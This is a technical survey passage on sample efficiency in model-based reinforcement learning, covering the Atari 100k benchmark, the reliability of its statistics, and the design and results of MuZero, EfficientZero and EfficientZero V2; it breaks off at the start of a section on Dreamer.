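# Sample efficiency of model-based reinforcement learning and its use in forecasting AI progress

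## What sample efficiency is and how it is measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error: it acts, observes the result and receives a numerical reward. Sample efficiency measures how little of this experience the agent needs to reach a given level of performance. Many of the field's best-known agents needed a great deal. AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, trained on 21 million games. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) estimate that a professional who plays about five games a day would need about 11,500 years to play that many.

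Sample efficiency hardly matters when the environment is a fast simulator. It matters more for a robot, which has to gather experience in real time with hardware that breaks. Model-based reinforcement learning tries to reduce the need for real experience by having the agent learn a model of its environment and then plan or practise inside it. Sample efficiency also interests people who forecast AI progress. In *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, Dorner (2021) argues that anyone who studies the future of employment or the misuse of AI should want to know how fast sample efficiency is improving, because many economically important tasks are expensive to simulate. The reliability of such forecasts depends partly on how researchers measure sample efficiency.

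### The terms of reinforcement learning

A sample is one step of interaction between an agent and its environment. In the Atari game Pong, a simple version of table tennis, the agent begins each step with an observation, which is the image on the screen (in practice the last four images, since a single image does not show which way the ball is moving). It then chooses an action, which is to move its bat up, move it down, or keep it still. The game returns a new observation and a reward of +1 if the agent wins a point, −1 if it loses one, and 0 otherwise.

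Training aims for a high return, the sum of the agent's future rewards. Later rewards usually count for less, so the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with a discount factor γ a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward received 100 steps later counts for about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one. The agent chooses actions using its policy, typically a neural network that takes an observation and gives a probability for each action. A value function estimates the return from a given situation if the agent keeps following its policy. An action-value function estimates the return if the agent first takes a particular action in that situation and then follows its policy.

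Sparse rewards are much of the reason agents need so many samples. In Pong, most steps give a reward of zero, and the movement that earned a point may have come dozens of steps earlier. The agent needs many rallies before its value estimates reflect which movements helped.

DQN, the deep Q-network that DeepMind published in 2015, is the usual point of reference for later work. It learns an action-value function directly from screen images and mostly picks the action with the highest value. It stores its past steps in a replay buffer and trains on them repeatedly, so it gets more out of each sample. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that performance deteriorated severely when DQN's developers turned replay off.

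DQN is model-free. After enough play it assigns a high value to moving up when the ball is in a certain place, but nothing in it predicts where the ball will go. A model-based agent also has a function that takes a situation and an action and predicts the next situation and the reward. AlphaZero's programmers supplied this function, since the rules of chess are known. Here we are concerned with the harder case, where the agent has to learn the function from the same limited experience it is trying to use sparingly.

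### What a learned model could save, and what it risks

A learned model might reduce the number of real samples in four ways. The most direct is to train the policy on imagined rollouts, which the model generates after being trained on real steps. This replaces some real experience with computation. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh et al., 2019) used about 15 million imagined steps and about 100,000 real ones. A replay buffer also lets an agent reuse its past experience, but it records only the results of actions the agent took, whereas a model can also predict the results of other actions, provided it is right about them.

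A model also gives the agent more to learn from at each step. The reward is a single number, usually zero. The next situation, even when compressed by a neural network, is a list of at least a few hundred numbers, and Ye and colleagues train their agent to predict all of them. An agent can get this benefit without planning. SPR (self-predictive representations), an agent from 2021, learns to predict its own future representations but chooses actions using an ordinary action-value function. This makes the distinction between model-based and model-free agents less clear, and makes it harder to credit a result to "having a model".

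An agent can use its model to plan before acting. It tries several candidate actions in the model, rates the resulting situations with its value function, and takes the action that scores best. The agent therefore acts better than it would using its policy alone, and storing this experience in the replay buffer gives it better training data.

Finally, an agent could use its model to direct exploration, by visiting parts of the environment where the model's predictions are poor. This could help in Freeway, where the player steers a chicken across a busy road. An agent that moves at random almost never gets across, because cars keep knocking the chicken back, so it almost never sees a reward. The evidence for this use is the weakest of the four, at least on Atari. Kaiser and colleagues noticed that good policies sometimes appeared very early in training and suggested that more directed exploration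 might reduce the training needed to well below 100,000 steps, but they left this to future work.

However, prediction errors compound. Each prediction in an imagined rollout is the input for the next, so a small early mistake can carry the rollout away from anything the real game would produce. As a crude illustration, suppose every imagined step has a 1% chance of going badly wrong. A rollout of 50 steps then has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, chance of staying sound. The chance falls to 37% at 100 steps and practically zero at 1,000. To limit these errors, Kaiser and colleagues restarted their rollouts every 50 steps from a real situation in the replay buffer. Rollouts of 25 steps did about as well, and rollouts of 100 did slightly worse. Because the agent cannot see consequences beyond the end of a short rollout, they had to add a value estimate at the last step to account for later rewards.

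The model's errors can impair what the policy learns. In Atlantis and Battle Zone, the model tended to leave out the bullets, which are very small on the screen, making it hard for the policy to learn to dodge them. Training also favours whatever behaviour earns reward inside the model, even when it earns that reward only because the model is wrong. Ye and colleagues call this problem model exploitation.

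### Two ways of measuring

Dorner defines an algorithm's sample efficiency, for a given task and score, as 1/S, where S is the number of samples it needs to reach that score. A new algorithm that reaches the same score with half the samples is twice as efficient.

Ye and colleagues turn this round, as most work on learning from few samples does. They fix a small number of samples and count the agent with the higher score as the more efficient one. This is convenient, because every agent trains for the same short time and every comparison has an answer. But it yields a ranking and no multiple. Twice the score does not mean twice the efficiency, as an invented pair of learning curves makes clear:

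| Real steps | Score of agent A | Score of agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 100,000 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 125,000 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

After 100,000 steps, B scores 0.60, twice A's score of 0.30. B needed 80,000 steps to reach 0.30, while A needed 100,000. To reach 0.60, B needed 100,000 steps and A needed 125,000. B is therefore 1.25 times as sample-efficient as A at both scores. The curves are steep here, so a small difference in efficiency produces a large difference in score. If A's curve had flattened after 100,000 steps, so that A needed a million steps to reach 0.60, B's score at 100,000 steps would still have been twice A's, but B would have been ten times as efficient at reaching 0.60.

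Dorner gives a further reason for preferring 1/S. The difficulty of raising a score varies between games and between levels of play, so it is unclear whether twice the score is twice as good, whereas sample counts can be meaningfully compared as ratios. The definition also has drawbacks. The ratio between two agents can change with the target score, and it is undefined if one of them levels off below the target. It also requires whole learning curves, which Dorner, whose paper measures trends in efficiency over several years, had to take from other people's publications. Extrapolating a rate of improvement requires ratios of this kind, but much of the literature reports scores at a fixed sample budget, which can't be converted into these ratios without the learning curves.

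### Atari 100k and its human reference

The fixed budget is usually that of Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 Atari games that goes back to Kaiser and colleagues' work on their agent SimPLe. An agent learns each game separately, from the screen, with 100,000 steps of real play.

The choice of games favors the agents somewhat. Kaiser and colleagues describe the 26 as games that existing model-free algorithms could solve, and note in a footnote that the final evaluation kept games on which either SimPLe or the model-free agent Rainbow did better than chance within 100,000 steps. Their result tables cover 36 games. The ten left out of the benchmark include Gravitar and Ice Hockey, on which SimPLe scored below a random player. The benchmark also omits Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent must make a long series of correct moves before it sees any reward. It therefore mostly tests how fast an agent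 learns after finding rewards, rather than its ability to find them. Private Eye passed the filter, but every agent that Ye and colleagues compare scores below 220 on it, against 69,571 for the human.

Papers state budgets in steps, frames or hours, and converting between them regularly causes confusion. Atari games run at 60 frames a second, and the agent normally chooses an action every four frames and repeats it in between. The Atari 100k budget of 100,000 steps is therefore 400,000 frames, or about 1.85 hours of play. (SimPLe used 102,400 steps, or about 114 minutes.) DQN trained on 200 million frames per game, which is 50 million steps, or 500 times the Atari 100k budget. That is about 926 hours, or 38.6 days, of uninterrupted play. Dorner's text gives this as "38.6 hours", which should read days.

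Raw scores are not comparable across games, since a good result is 20 points in Pong and tens of thousands in Crazy Climber. Researchers therefore use the human-normalised score:

(agent's score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score)

The normalised score is 0 for a random player and 1 for the reference human. Ye and colleagues list Pong scores of −20.7 for the random player, 14.6 for the human and 12.8 for SimPLe. SimPLe's normalised score is therefore (12.8 + 20.7) / (14.6 + 20.7) = 33.5 / 35.3, or 0.95.

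In the original DQN results, the human score that defines 100% came from a professional games tester, according to Google Research. The human reference scores used for Atari 100k are also old. For Alien, Breakout, Road Runner and several other games, they match a table in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015). Ye and colleagues say the human had about two hours to get familiar with each game before the test. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) calls this a beginner's baseline and reports that the median of the recorded world records is about 4,400% on the same scale. The two descriptions are compatible, since a professional tester with two hours' practice can still be a beginner at a particular game.

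A score of 1 on Atari 100k is a low bar for skill, and "superhuman" is a misleading word for passing it, because the score overstates how well the agent plays relative to people who know the game. For sample efficiency, a human with two hours of play seems a sensible comparison, because human and agent have had roughly the same amount of practice. But Kaiser and colleagues observe that people come to a new game already knowing that balls roll and planes fly, while their agent starts from an untrained network. A score of 1 therefore understates how much the agent learned in its two hours relative to the human.

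### Averages, and how far to trust them

SimPLe's score of 12.8 on Pong is an average over five training runs that differed only by chance. The standard deviation was 17.2, and the median run scored 20.7, close to the maximum of 21. These figures are only possible if four runs won nearly every point and the fifth lost nearly every point, scoring about −18, so no run scored near 12.8.

Scores are averaged a second time across the 26 games, and the result depends heavily on whether that average is a mean or a median. A few games with very high normalised scores can dominate the mean. In Ye and colleagues' table, SimPLe has a mean of 0.443, about two fifths of which comes from two games, Krull and Crazy Climber. Its median is only 0.144. DQN after its 200 million frames has a mean of 2.20 on the same games and a median of 0.959, so it plays at more than twice the human level by the mean and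 slightly below it by the median. The median has a weakness too, because an agent could drop to zero on nearly half the games without changing it.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends the interquartile mean instead. This metric pools the scores from all games and runs, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Five runs on each of 26 games give 130 scores, so it averages the middle 65. A single extreme score can't dominate the result, but a collapse in performance on many games still lowers it.

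Agarwal and colleagues' larger contribution was to test how reliable the published comparisons were. Most results on Atari 100k came from three or five runs per game. They trained five well-known algorithms 100 times each on every game, then drew small random samples from each set of 100 runs to see what a paper with only a few runs might have reported. This took thousands of GPU-days, which partly explains why nobody had done it before.

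The medians were very unstable. A reliable median on Atari 100k takes closer to 50 or 100 runs than the 20 or 30 that experimenters usually considered plenty. Even with 100 runs each, two experiments with the same algorithm could give medians 20% apart. With five runs, the advantage of SPR over DrQ had a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to +0.18, which is compatible with SPR being worse. At least one published ranking was probably wrong. The literature placed OTRainbow ahead of DER, both retuned versions of Rainbow, but the hundred runs suggest that DER may be better. Small samples also shift the median systematically, by an amount that differs between algorithms. For SPR, the shift between five runs and a hundred was 0.03, over a third of its average improvement over a version of DrQ.

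The interquartile mean depends much less on the number of runs. For SPR, its expected value with three runs differed from that with a hundred by 0.006, compared with 0.05 for the median. Agarwal and colleagues found that their method of computing confidence intervals was reliable from about ten runs. Large jumps on the benchmark, such as a median rising from 0.2 to 1.0, are not due to luck, but steps of a few hundredths may be, and a trend line fitted through successive records will include a number of those.

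Agarwal and colleagues also found a problem that more runs would not have fixed. The published results for CURL, a model-free agent with an added task for learning image features, used the best of ten evaluations during training instead of the usual final performance. These results had suggested that CURL was better than DER, but the difference between the two scoring rules was larger than the difference between the algorithms, and DER scored far above CURL when Agarwal and colleagues evaluated it by CURL's rule.

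## MuZero and EfficientZero: planning with a learned model

AlphaZero plans by trying out moves in a simulator that its programmers wrote from the rules of the game. MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2019, plans in much the same way but learns a substitute for the simulator from its own experience. DeepMind aimed for high scores rather than low sample counts, and the main version of MuZero trained on 20 billion frames per Atari game, a hundred times as many as DQN. EfficientZero, which Ye and colleagues built on MuZero two years later, passed the human reference on the median game of Atari 100k after 400,000 frames. The two agents share most of their machinery, so their differences show fairly directly what planning needs when data is scarce.

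### MuZero's three networks

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe a model that consists of three neural networks:

- The representation network h turns recent observations into a hidden state, a block of numbers that stands for the current situation: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t). On Atari its input is the last 32 screens and the last 32 actions.
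- The dynamics network g takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- The prediction network f takes a hidden state and gives a policy and a value for it: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ).

The superscript k counts imagined steps and the subscript t counts real ones. MuZero can simulate any sequence of actions by applying g repeatedly, without taking those actions in the game.

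SimPLe's model predicts the next screen, whereas MuZero's is trained only to predict rewards, values and policies after a series of actions. Its hidden state therefore does not need to contain enough information to redraw the screen. In Pong, it must encode the ball's path but can omit the background colour. This saves a lot of capacity, because most of what is on a screen does not affect what to do next. However, the dynamics network can then learn how the game works only from rewards, values and policies, which proved sufficient with 20 billion frames but not with 400,000.

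### The tree search

Before each real action, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search. The tree starts with the hidden state for the current screen, and each simulation adds one imagined state. MuZero runs 50 simulations per action on Atari and 800 per move in board games.

A simulation begins by walking down the tree from the root. At each node it takes the action a that maximises

Q(s,a) + P(s,a) · [√(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))] · [c₁ + log((Σ_b N(s,b) + c₂ + 1) / c₂)]

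Here Q(s,a) is the average return the search has found so far after taking a in state s, P(s,a) is the probability the policy network gives to a, and N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried a in s. The sums run over all actions b available in s. The Q term favours actions with high average returns so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus for actions that the policy network rates highly and that the search has tried less often than the others. The constants are c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19,652, so with only 50 simulations the logarithm stays below 0.003 and the last bracket is about 1.25.

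When the walk reaches an action that the search has not yet tried, the dynamics network predicts the reward and the next hidden state, and the prediction network predicts a value v and a policy for that state. The search then updates the Q of each action on the path by averaging in the discounted sum of the predicted rewards from that action onward and v. For an action three steps above the new state, this sum is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³v.

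Game scores can be any size, while the bonus is on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. MuZero therefore rescales Q by subtracting the lowest Q in the tree and dividing by the difference between the highest and the lowest.

Take an invented position in Pong. The policy network gives a probability of 0.5 to moving up, 0.3 to keeping still and 0.2 to moving down. The search has tried each action once and found returns of −0.6, −0.2 and +0.2, which rescale to 0, 0.5 and 1. The bonus for moving up is 0.5 × (√3 / 2) × 1.25 = 0.54. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that all predicted rewards are zero and that there is no discounting. The next three simulations then start like this:

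| Simulation | Up (Q + bonus) | Still (Q + bonus) | Down (Q + bonus) | First action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 + 0.54 = 0.54 | 0.50 + 0.32 = 0.82 | 1.00 + 0.22 = 1.22 | Down |
| 2 | 0.33 + 0.63 = 0.96 | 1.00 + 0.38 = 1.38 | 0.83 + 0.17 = 1.00 | Still |
| 3 | 0.20 + 0.70 = 0.90 | 0.80 + 0.28 = 1.08 | 0.50 + 0.19 = 0.69 | Still |

Simulation 1 moves down, then down again. The prediction network gives the new state a value of −0.8 because the bat has overshot the ball, and the average for moving down falls to (0.2 − 0.8) / 2 = −0.3. The lowest Q in the tree is now −0.8 and the highest is −0.2, so the rescaled figures change for all three actions, and keeping still scores highest. Simulation 2 keeps still, then tries another action and gets a value of 0.2. This raises the average for keeping still from −0.2 to 0, so simulation 3 keeps still again.

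### From search results to training targets

Suppose after 50 simulations the search has tried moving up 8 times, staying still 34 times and moving down 8 times. These counts give proportions of 0.16, 0.68 and 0.16, whereas the policy network's initial probabilities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The proportions are usually a better policy than the network's own because they reflect what the search found. MuZero samples its real action from them and stores them as a target, π_t, that the policy network is trained to reproduce, so later searches start from better probabilities.

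The value network learns from a mixture of real rewards and search. Writing u_t for the real reward that follows the action at step t, the target is

z_t = u_t + γu_{t+1} + … + γⁿ⁻¹u_{t+n−1} + γⁿν_{t+n}

where ν_{t+n} is the value that the search found n steps later. MuZero uses n = 10 on Atari. The target for the reward prediction is simply the observed reward.

To train, MuZero takes a stored segment of play, encodes its first screen, and runs the dynamics network forward for five steps using the actions the agent took. At each step it compares the predicted reward, value and policy with their targets and adds up the errors. It then adjusts all three networks together, so the hidden states come to hold whatever information reduces those errors.

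Schrittwieser and colleagues tested how much search contributes by replacing MuZero's training method with Q-learning, the model-free method behind DQN, while keeping the network size and amount of training the same. On Ms. Pacman, the model-free version learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. The comparison is clean but covers only one game. Search during play mattered less on Atari. A trained MuZero did well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network, and extra simulations stopped helping at about 100. In Go, however, playing strength kept rising with searches up to a hundred times longer than those in training. The researchers suggest that the model is probably less accurate on Atari. Search seems to help there mainly during training, by providing better targets.

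MuZero reached a median of 2,041% of the human score across 57 games, using 20 billion frames per game. R2D2, a model-free agent, reached 1,921% using 37.5 billion. MuZero scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. Planning with a learned model does not help much when the agent has never encountered a reward for the model to predict.

### Reanalyse

Stored targets go out of date. A game from early in training carries visit counts from a search that relied on poor networks, so an agent that trains on those counts a week later learns to imitate its own weak early play. Reanalyse, a variant in the same paper, reruns the search on stored observations with the current networks. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the recorded observations and actions stay the same while the targets improve. Reanalyse requires extra computation but no new samples.

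MuZero Reanalyze used the fresh policy targets in 80% of training updates. It also drew 2.0 training samples per state instead of 0.1, and its value targets included five steps of real rewards instead of ten. With 200 million frames per game, it reached a median score of 731%, against 431% for the best model-free agent in the comparison. *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021) extends the idea to learning entirely from recorded play, and reports better results than earlier methods both in that setting and at several online data budgets.

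Even so, 200 million frames is far more than Atari 100k allows. When Ye and colleagues ran MuZero with Reanalyse on that benchmark, its mean score was 0.562 and its median was 0.227. SPR, which does not plan, had a median of 0.415. Ye and colleagues traced MuZero's poor result to three weaknesses and made one change to address each.

### The consistency loss

MuZero's dynamics network learns only from rewards, values and policies. When data is scarce, rewards are mostly zero, and the value and policy targets come from a search that relies on the same poor model. EfficientZero adds a target that does not depend on rewards or the search. After the agent takes action a_t, the representation network turns the next screen into a hidden state s_{t+1}. EfficientZero trains the dynamics network so that its predicted hidden state, ŝ_{t+1}, matches s_{t+1}. Each hidden state consists of 64 planes of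 6 × 6 values, so each real step now supplies 2,304 numbers to learn from as well as one reward.

The extra loss, which descends from SPR's, is

L = −cos( sg(P₁(s_{t+1})), P₂(P₁(ŝ_{t+1})) )

P₁ and P₂ are small networks that transform the states before the comparison, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The operator sg stops training from changing anything on its side of the comparison, so the prediction moves towards the state computed from the real screen. Without sg, the networks could minimise the loss by mapping every screen to the same vector. EfficientZero applies the loss to each of five successive predicted states and gives it twice the weight of the policy loss.

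To see what the consistency loss did, Ye and colleagues froze two agents, one trained with the loss and one without, and trained a decoder to redraw the screen from each agent's hidden states. The decoder redrew the current screen well for both agents. From predicted states, it could redraw the basic scene only for the agent trained with the loss. The other agent's dynamics network produced states unlike any from its representation network, and such states are a poor basis for a search several steps deep.

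### The value prefix

In Pong, if the ball is heading past a bat that isn't moving, it is easy to tell that the player will lose the point, but much harder to tell whether this will happen in 11 steps or 12. MuZero predicts the reward at each step separately, so it has to get the timing right. Its predicted states also become less precise the further ahead they lie, a problem that Ye and colleagues call state aliasing.

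The search does not need the exact moment, since it only uses the rewards as part of a sum:

Q(s_t, a) = Σ_{i=0}^{k−1} γⁱr_{t+i} + γᵏv_{t+k}

EfficientZero therefore directly predicts the sum of rewards, called the value prefix. An LSTM, a network that carries a memory from one step to the next, takes the predicted states in order and outputs the running total after each one.

This seems to help because of how networks learn from limited data. In principle, predictions of single rewards can add up to the right total even when the timing is uncertain. If the point could fall on any of three steps, a network can predict −1/3 for each, and the total is still −1. But when Ye and colleagues trained both kinds of predictor on the same 100,000 steps of play from a half-trained Pong agent, the network that predicted single rewards had the lower error on its training data and a much higher error on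 held-out data when predicting five steps ahead. It had apparently memorised when points fell in the games it had seen.

### The off-policy correction

The value target z_t sums the real rewards from stored play and then adds a value estimate. Those rewards came from the policy the agent followed at the time. If that policy was much worse than the current one, the target reflects mistakes the agent would no longer make. Reanalyse does not fix this, because a new search cannot change what happened in the recorded game.

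EfficientZero uses fewer real rewards the older the data is, and then relies on a new search from the state where it stops:

z_t = Σ_{i=0}^{l−1} γⁱu_{t+i} + γˡν_{t+l}

l = k − ⌊(T_now − T_data) / (0.3 · T_total)⌋, kept between 1 and k

Here k is 5, T_total is 100,000 training steps, and ν_{t+l} is the average value at the root of a search run with the current networks. The number of real rewards falls by one for every 30,000 training steps since the agent recorded the data.

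Suppose that the agent recorded a stretch of play at training step 20,000 and uses it again at step 90,000. The age is 70,000 steps, and 70,000 / 30,000 rounds down to 2, so l is 3. Say that the five stored rewards are 0, 1, 0, −1 and 0, where the −1 comes from a mistake on the fourth step, and that the value network puts the state after all five steps at 2.0. EfficientZero's discount factor is 0.997⁴, or 0.988. The uncorrected target is

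0.988 × 1 − 0.988³ × 1 + 0.988⁵ × 2.0 = 0.988 − 0.965 + 1.883 = 1.91

The corrected target stops after three rewards, just before the mistake. If the new search finds a way to avoid it and puts that state at 2.0, the target is

0.988 × 1 + 0.988³ × 2.0 = 0.988 + 1.929 = 2.92

The difference is almost exactly the one point that the old policy lost and the current policy would keep. However, the corrected target depends more on the model, and if the search is wrong about the mistake being avoidable, 2.92 is too high. This is why EfficientZero keeps some of the real rewards.

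Ye and colleagues measured the effect on Up N Down, a driving game, by comparing the targets with the returns that the final agent obtained in actual play. The correction reduced the average error of the targets from 0.657 to 0.569 for data from training step 20,000, and from 0.441 to 0.397 for data from step 100,000. It therefore removes only a modest part of the error, and old data remains less useful than new data.

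EfficientZero also makes smaller changes to MuZero, including one to how Q is rescaled. Early in a run, when there is little data, all the values in a tree may lie between 0 and 0.0001. Rescaling then turns values of 0.00001 and 0.00005 into 0.1 and 0.5, which magnifies noise into large differences in the search. EfficientZero never divides by less than 0.01, so the same two values become 0.001 and 0.005. Its networks are also much smaller than MuZero's, with one residual block (a standard group of layers) in the dynamics network instead of 16.

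### Scores on Atari 100k

| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero under the same settings | 0.562 | 0.227 |
| EfficientZero | 1.943 | 1.090 |
| EfficientZero without the consistency loss | 0.881 | 0.340 |
| EfficientZero without the value prefix | 1.482 | 0.552 |
| EfficientZero without the off-policy correction | 1.475 | 0.836 |

EfficientZero scored higher than the human on 14 of the 26 games. Its median score was higher than DQN's after 200 million frames, but its mean was lower.

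Breakout has an outsized effect on the mean. EfficientZero scored 414.1 there, against 30.5 for the human and 1.7 for a random player, which gives a normalised score of 412.4 / 28.8, or about 14.3. Divided by 26, that adds 0.55 to the mean, and the mean over the other 25 games would be 1.45. The median is the average of the two middle scores, Q*bert at 1.02 and Pong at 1.16, so it is also sensitive to a single game. If the normalised score on Q*bert alone had been 0.74, the median would have been 0.95, below the human level.

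EfficientZero's scores also vary widely between games. On 11 games it got less than half the human score, and on six of these, including Alien and Seaquest, less than a tenth. On Freeway, the road-crossing game, all three training runs scored exactly 21.8, as did MuZero and every version of EfficientZero with a part removed. They had probably all settled on the same fixed behaviour, such as always moving up. Few of the games are near the human level, so "human-level on Atari after two hours" fairly describes the median but not a typical game.

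Ye and colleagues published two sets of figures. The first version of their paper and the copy in the conference proceedings give a mean of 1.904 and a median of 1.160. The revised version averages three training runs per game, and the runs differ a good deal. On Asterix they scored 15,031, 18,422 and 43,220. Three runs is too few for a reliable median by the standards of Agarwal and colleagues, but the median's rise from 0.415 to 1.090 is much too large to be due to luck.

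All three changes matter, and the consistency loss matters most. Without it, EfficientZero's median falls to 0.340, below that of SPR, which has a similar loss but no tree search, although EfficientZero's mean is still higher. Much of EfficientZero's advantage over MuZero therefore comes from having more to learn from at each step, and the search helps once the model is good enough to search in. With plentiful data, the consistency loss still speeds up training, but the value prefix helps mainly at the start and the off-policy correction is unnecessary.

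The more detailed results deserve less trust. The scores for agents with a component removed are identical in both versions of the paper, so the revision apparently updated only the full agent's scores. On Q*bert, EfficientZero without the off-policy correction scored 13,638 in the main comparison but 3,948 in a further test on eight games, which used slightly shorter training. That further test is also the evidence that shortening the run of real rewards matters more than the new search at the end of it.

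### Simulated control and the cost in computing time

Ye and colleagues also tested EfficientZero on three tasks from DMControl, a set of simulated control problems in which an agent can score at most 1,000 points per episode. Each agent had 100,000 steps. The comparison included a version of SAC, a model-free method, that received the exact positions and speeds of the objects instead of images.

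| Task | MuZero | CURL | SAC with exact state | EfficientZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, swing up | 219 | 582 | 835 | 813 |
| Reacher, easy | 493 | 538 | 746 | 952 |
| Ball in cup, catch | 542 | 769 | 746 | 942 |

Matching or beating an agent that sees the true state is impressive, but Ye and colleagues chose a narrow set of tasks because the search has to list the available actions. A motor can apply any force within a range, so they divided each range into five settings. A machine with two motors then has 25 possible actions, which is manageable, but one with six has 15,625, far more than 50 simulations can cover.

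Training EfficientZero on one Atari game took seven hours on four GPUs. Ye and colleagues compare this with 12 hours on 64 TPUs for MuZero, while Schrittwieser and colleagues report using 40 TPUs per game. By either figure, EfficientZero uses much less computation in total than MuZero, but far more per sample. It makes 120,000 updates, each on 256 stored sequences, so it draws about 31 million sequences from a store of 100,000 steps. Nearly all of them need new searches of 50 simulations each, for a total of at least 1.5 billion imagined steps.

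As a result, EfficientZero spends seven hours computing for less than two hours of play. For a robot, computation could become the bottleneck instead of data collection. *SpeedyZero* (Mei, Gao and colleagues, 2023) spread the work over several machines and trained 14.5 times as fast, mastering Atari games in 35 minutes with 300,000 samples, three times the Atari 100k allowance. Collecting those samples at normal playing speed would take more than five hours, so training in 35 minutes is possible only because an Atari emulator can run faster than real time. *LightZero* (2023), a software library and benchmark for agents of this kind, proposes a less computationally demanding form of Reanalyse that searches often from the data from which the agent can learn most, such as unfamiliar situations with large value errors, and less often from the rest.

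### EfficientZero V2

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) designed *EfficientZero V2* to handle continuous actions as well. It builds on Gumbel search, a 2021 variant of MuZero's search that draws a limited number of candidate actions at the root, divides its simulations among them, and repeatedly discards the weaker ones until one remains. With continuous actions, V2 draws some root candidates from the current policy and others from a flattened version of it, to include actions the policy would rarely choose. Deeper in the tree, it draws fewer candidates, all from the current policy, so that the search can look further ahead.

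Wang and colleagues prove that the chosen action is at least as good as the policy's average action. The search picks the candidate with the highest Q, which is never below the average Q of the candidates drawn from the policy, and that average approaches the policy's true average as the number of candidates grows. In practice there are few candidates and Q comes from a learned model, so the guarantee holds only approximately. The experiments are more persuasive. V2 uses 32 simulations, but on the control tasks in their comparison it did better with eight than an earlier search for continuous actions did with 50.

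V2 also changes the value target. EfficientZero shortens the run of real rewards for old data. V2 drops the real rewards from old data entirely and uses the average result of all the simulations in a new search:

V(s₀) = (1/N) Σₙ [ Σ_t γᵗr̂_t + γ^{H(n)}v(ŝ_{H(n)}) ]

where N is the number of simulations, the inner sum covers the predicted rewards along simulation n, and H(n) is the depth that it reached. Wang and colleagues show that the error of this estimate has a limit that grows with the errors of the model. A young model makes large errors, so V2 keeps the ordinary target with real rewards early in training, and later for recently recorded data. Tests on control tasks favoured this mixture over using the ordinary target throughout.

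On Atari 100k, Wang and colleagues report a mean score of 2.428 and a median of 1.286 for EfficientZero V2. They list 2.247 and 0.917 for BBF, a model-free agent, and 1.120 and 0.490 for DreamerV3, which trains its policy on imagined rollouts. V2's scores on the individual games don't quite match the reported averages, and give a mean of about 2.68 and a median of about 1.23. Both sets of figures are higher than EfficientZero's, but the median is at most 18% higher, and Agarwal and colleagues found that two experiments with the same algorithm could differ by 20%. Asterix, Breakout and Demon Attack account for nearly half of the sum used to calculate V2's mean, while its score on Freeway was zero.

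The evidence on control tasks is stronger, because the gaps are larger and the old method could hardly attempt these tasks. On 20 tasks with image input and 100,000 or 200,000 steps, V2 averaged 726 points and DreamerV3 averaged 499. On 20 tasks with direct measurements of the machine's state and half as many steps, V2 averaged 723, well ahead of DreamerV3's 517 but slightly behind the 741 of TD-MPC2, another agent that plans with a learned model. TD-MPC2 predicts 9,216 states for each decision, compared with 32 for V2.

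Wang and colleagues claim that EfficientZero V2 outperforms DreamerV3 on 50 of 66 tasks, though their score tables show it ahead on 56. They took DreamerV3's scores from its developers' published data. They also note that V2's lead over other agents narrows as experience increases.

### Search-based agents since 2024

*Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (July 2025) still named EfficientZero V2 as having the best result on Atari 100k. Later work has mostly changed individual components. *TransZero* (2025) uses a transformer to expand MuZero's search tree in parallel, instead of one state at a time. *Twice Sequential Monte Carlo for Tree Search* (2025) changes the search procedure. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) keeps V2's planning but uses a model that represents the objects in a scene separately. It predicts rewards, values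 and policies with a graph neural network, which is suited to relations between things.

V2 has also been used as a baseline outside Atari. *Reason to Play* (2026), which compares how people and reasoning models learn new games, includes V2 as its model-based learner. The experimenters gave it easier warm-up levels for each game and tuned its settings separately for each one, whereas V2's developers had used one shared configuration. The model-free agent received the same help, so this doesn't indicate a weakness specific to planning. However, a sample count doesn't include the help behind V2's results in this study.

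Researchers increasingly compare agents with others of the same type, which makes it harder to tell how far ahead search-based agents are. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* excludes agents with look-ahead search from its comparison for fairness. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) cites V2, but its table of Atari 100k scores contains only model-free agents.

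## Dreamer and its successors: practising inside a learned model

MuZero and EfficientZero run a search in their model before every real action. Dreamer, a line of agents that Danijar Hafner and colleagues started in 2019, uses its model only for practice. It trains a policy on imagined rollouts, as SimPLe does, and follows that policy in the real environment without searching. Dreamer's rollouts are sequences of compact states rather than the predicted screens that SimPLe uses.

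Dreamer grew out of PlaNet, an agent that used a similar model but made a new plan before each action (see the overview *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). The first Dreamer could only handle continuous control, such as moving a simulated robot's joints. DreamerV2 passed human performance on Atari. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) presents the third version, DreamerV3, which learns more than 150 tasks with almost the same settings for each.

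### The two parts of the state

Dreamer's state at step t has a deterministic part h_t and a random part z_t. Three networks produce them:

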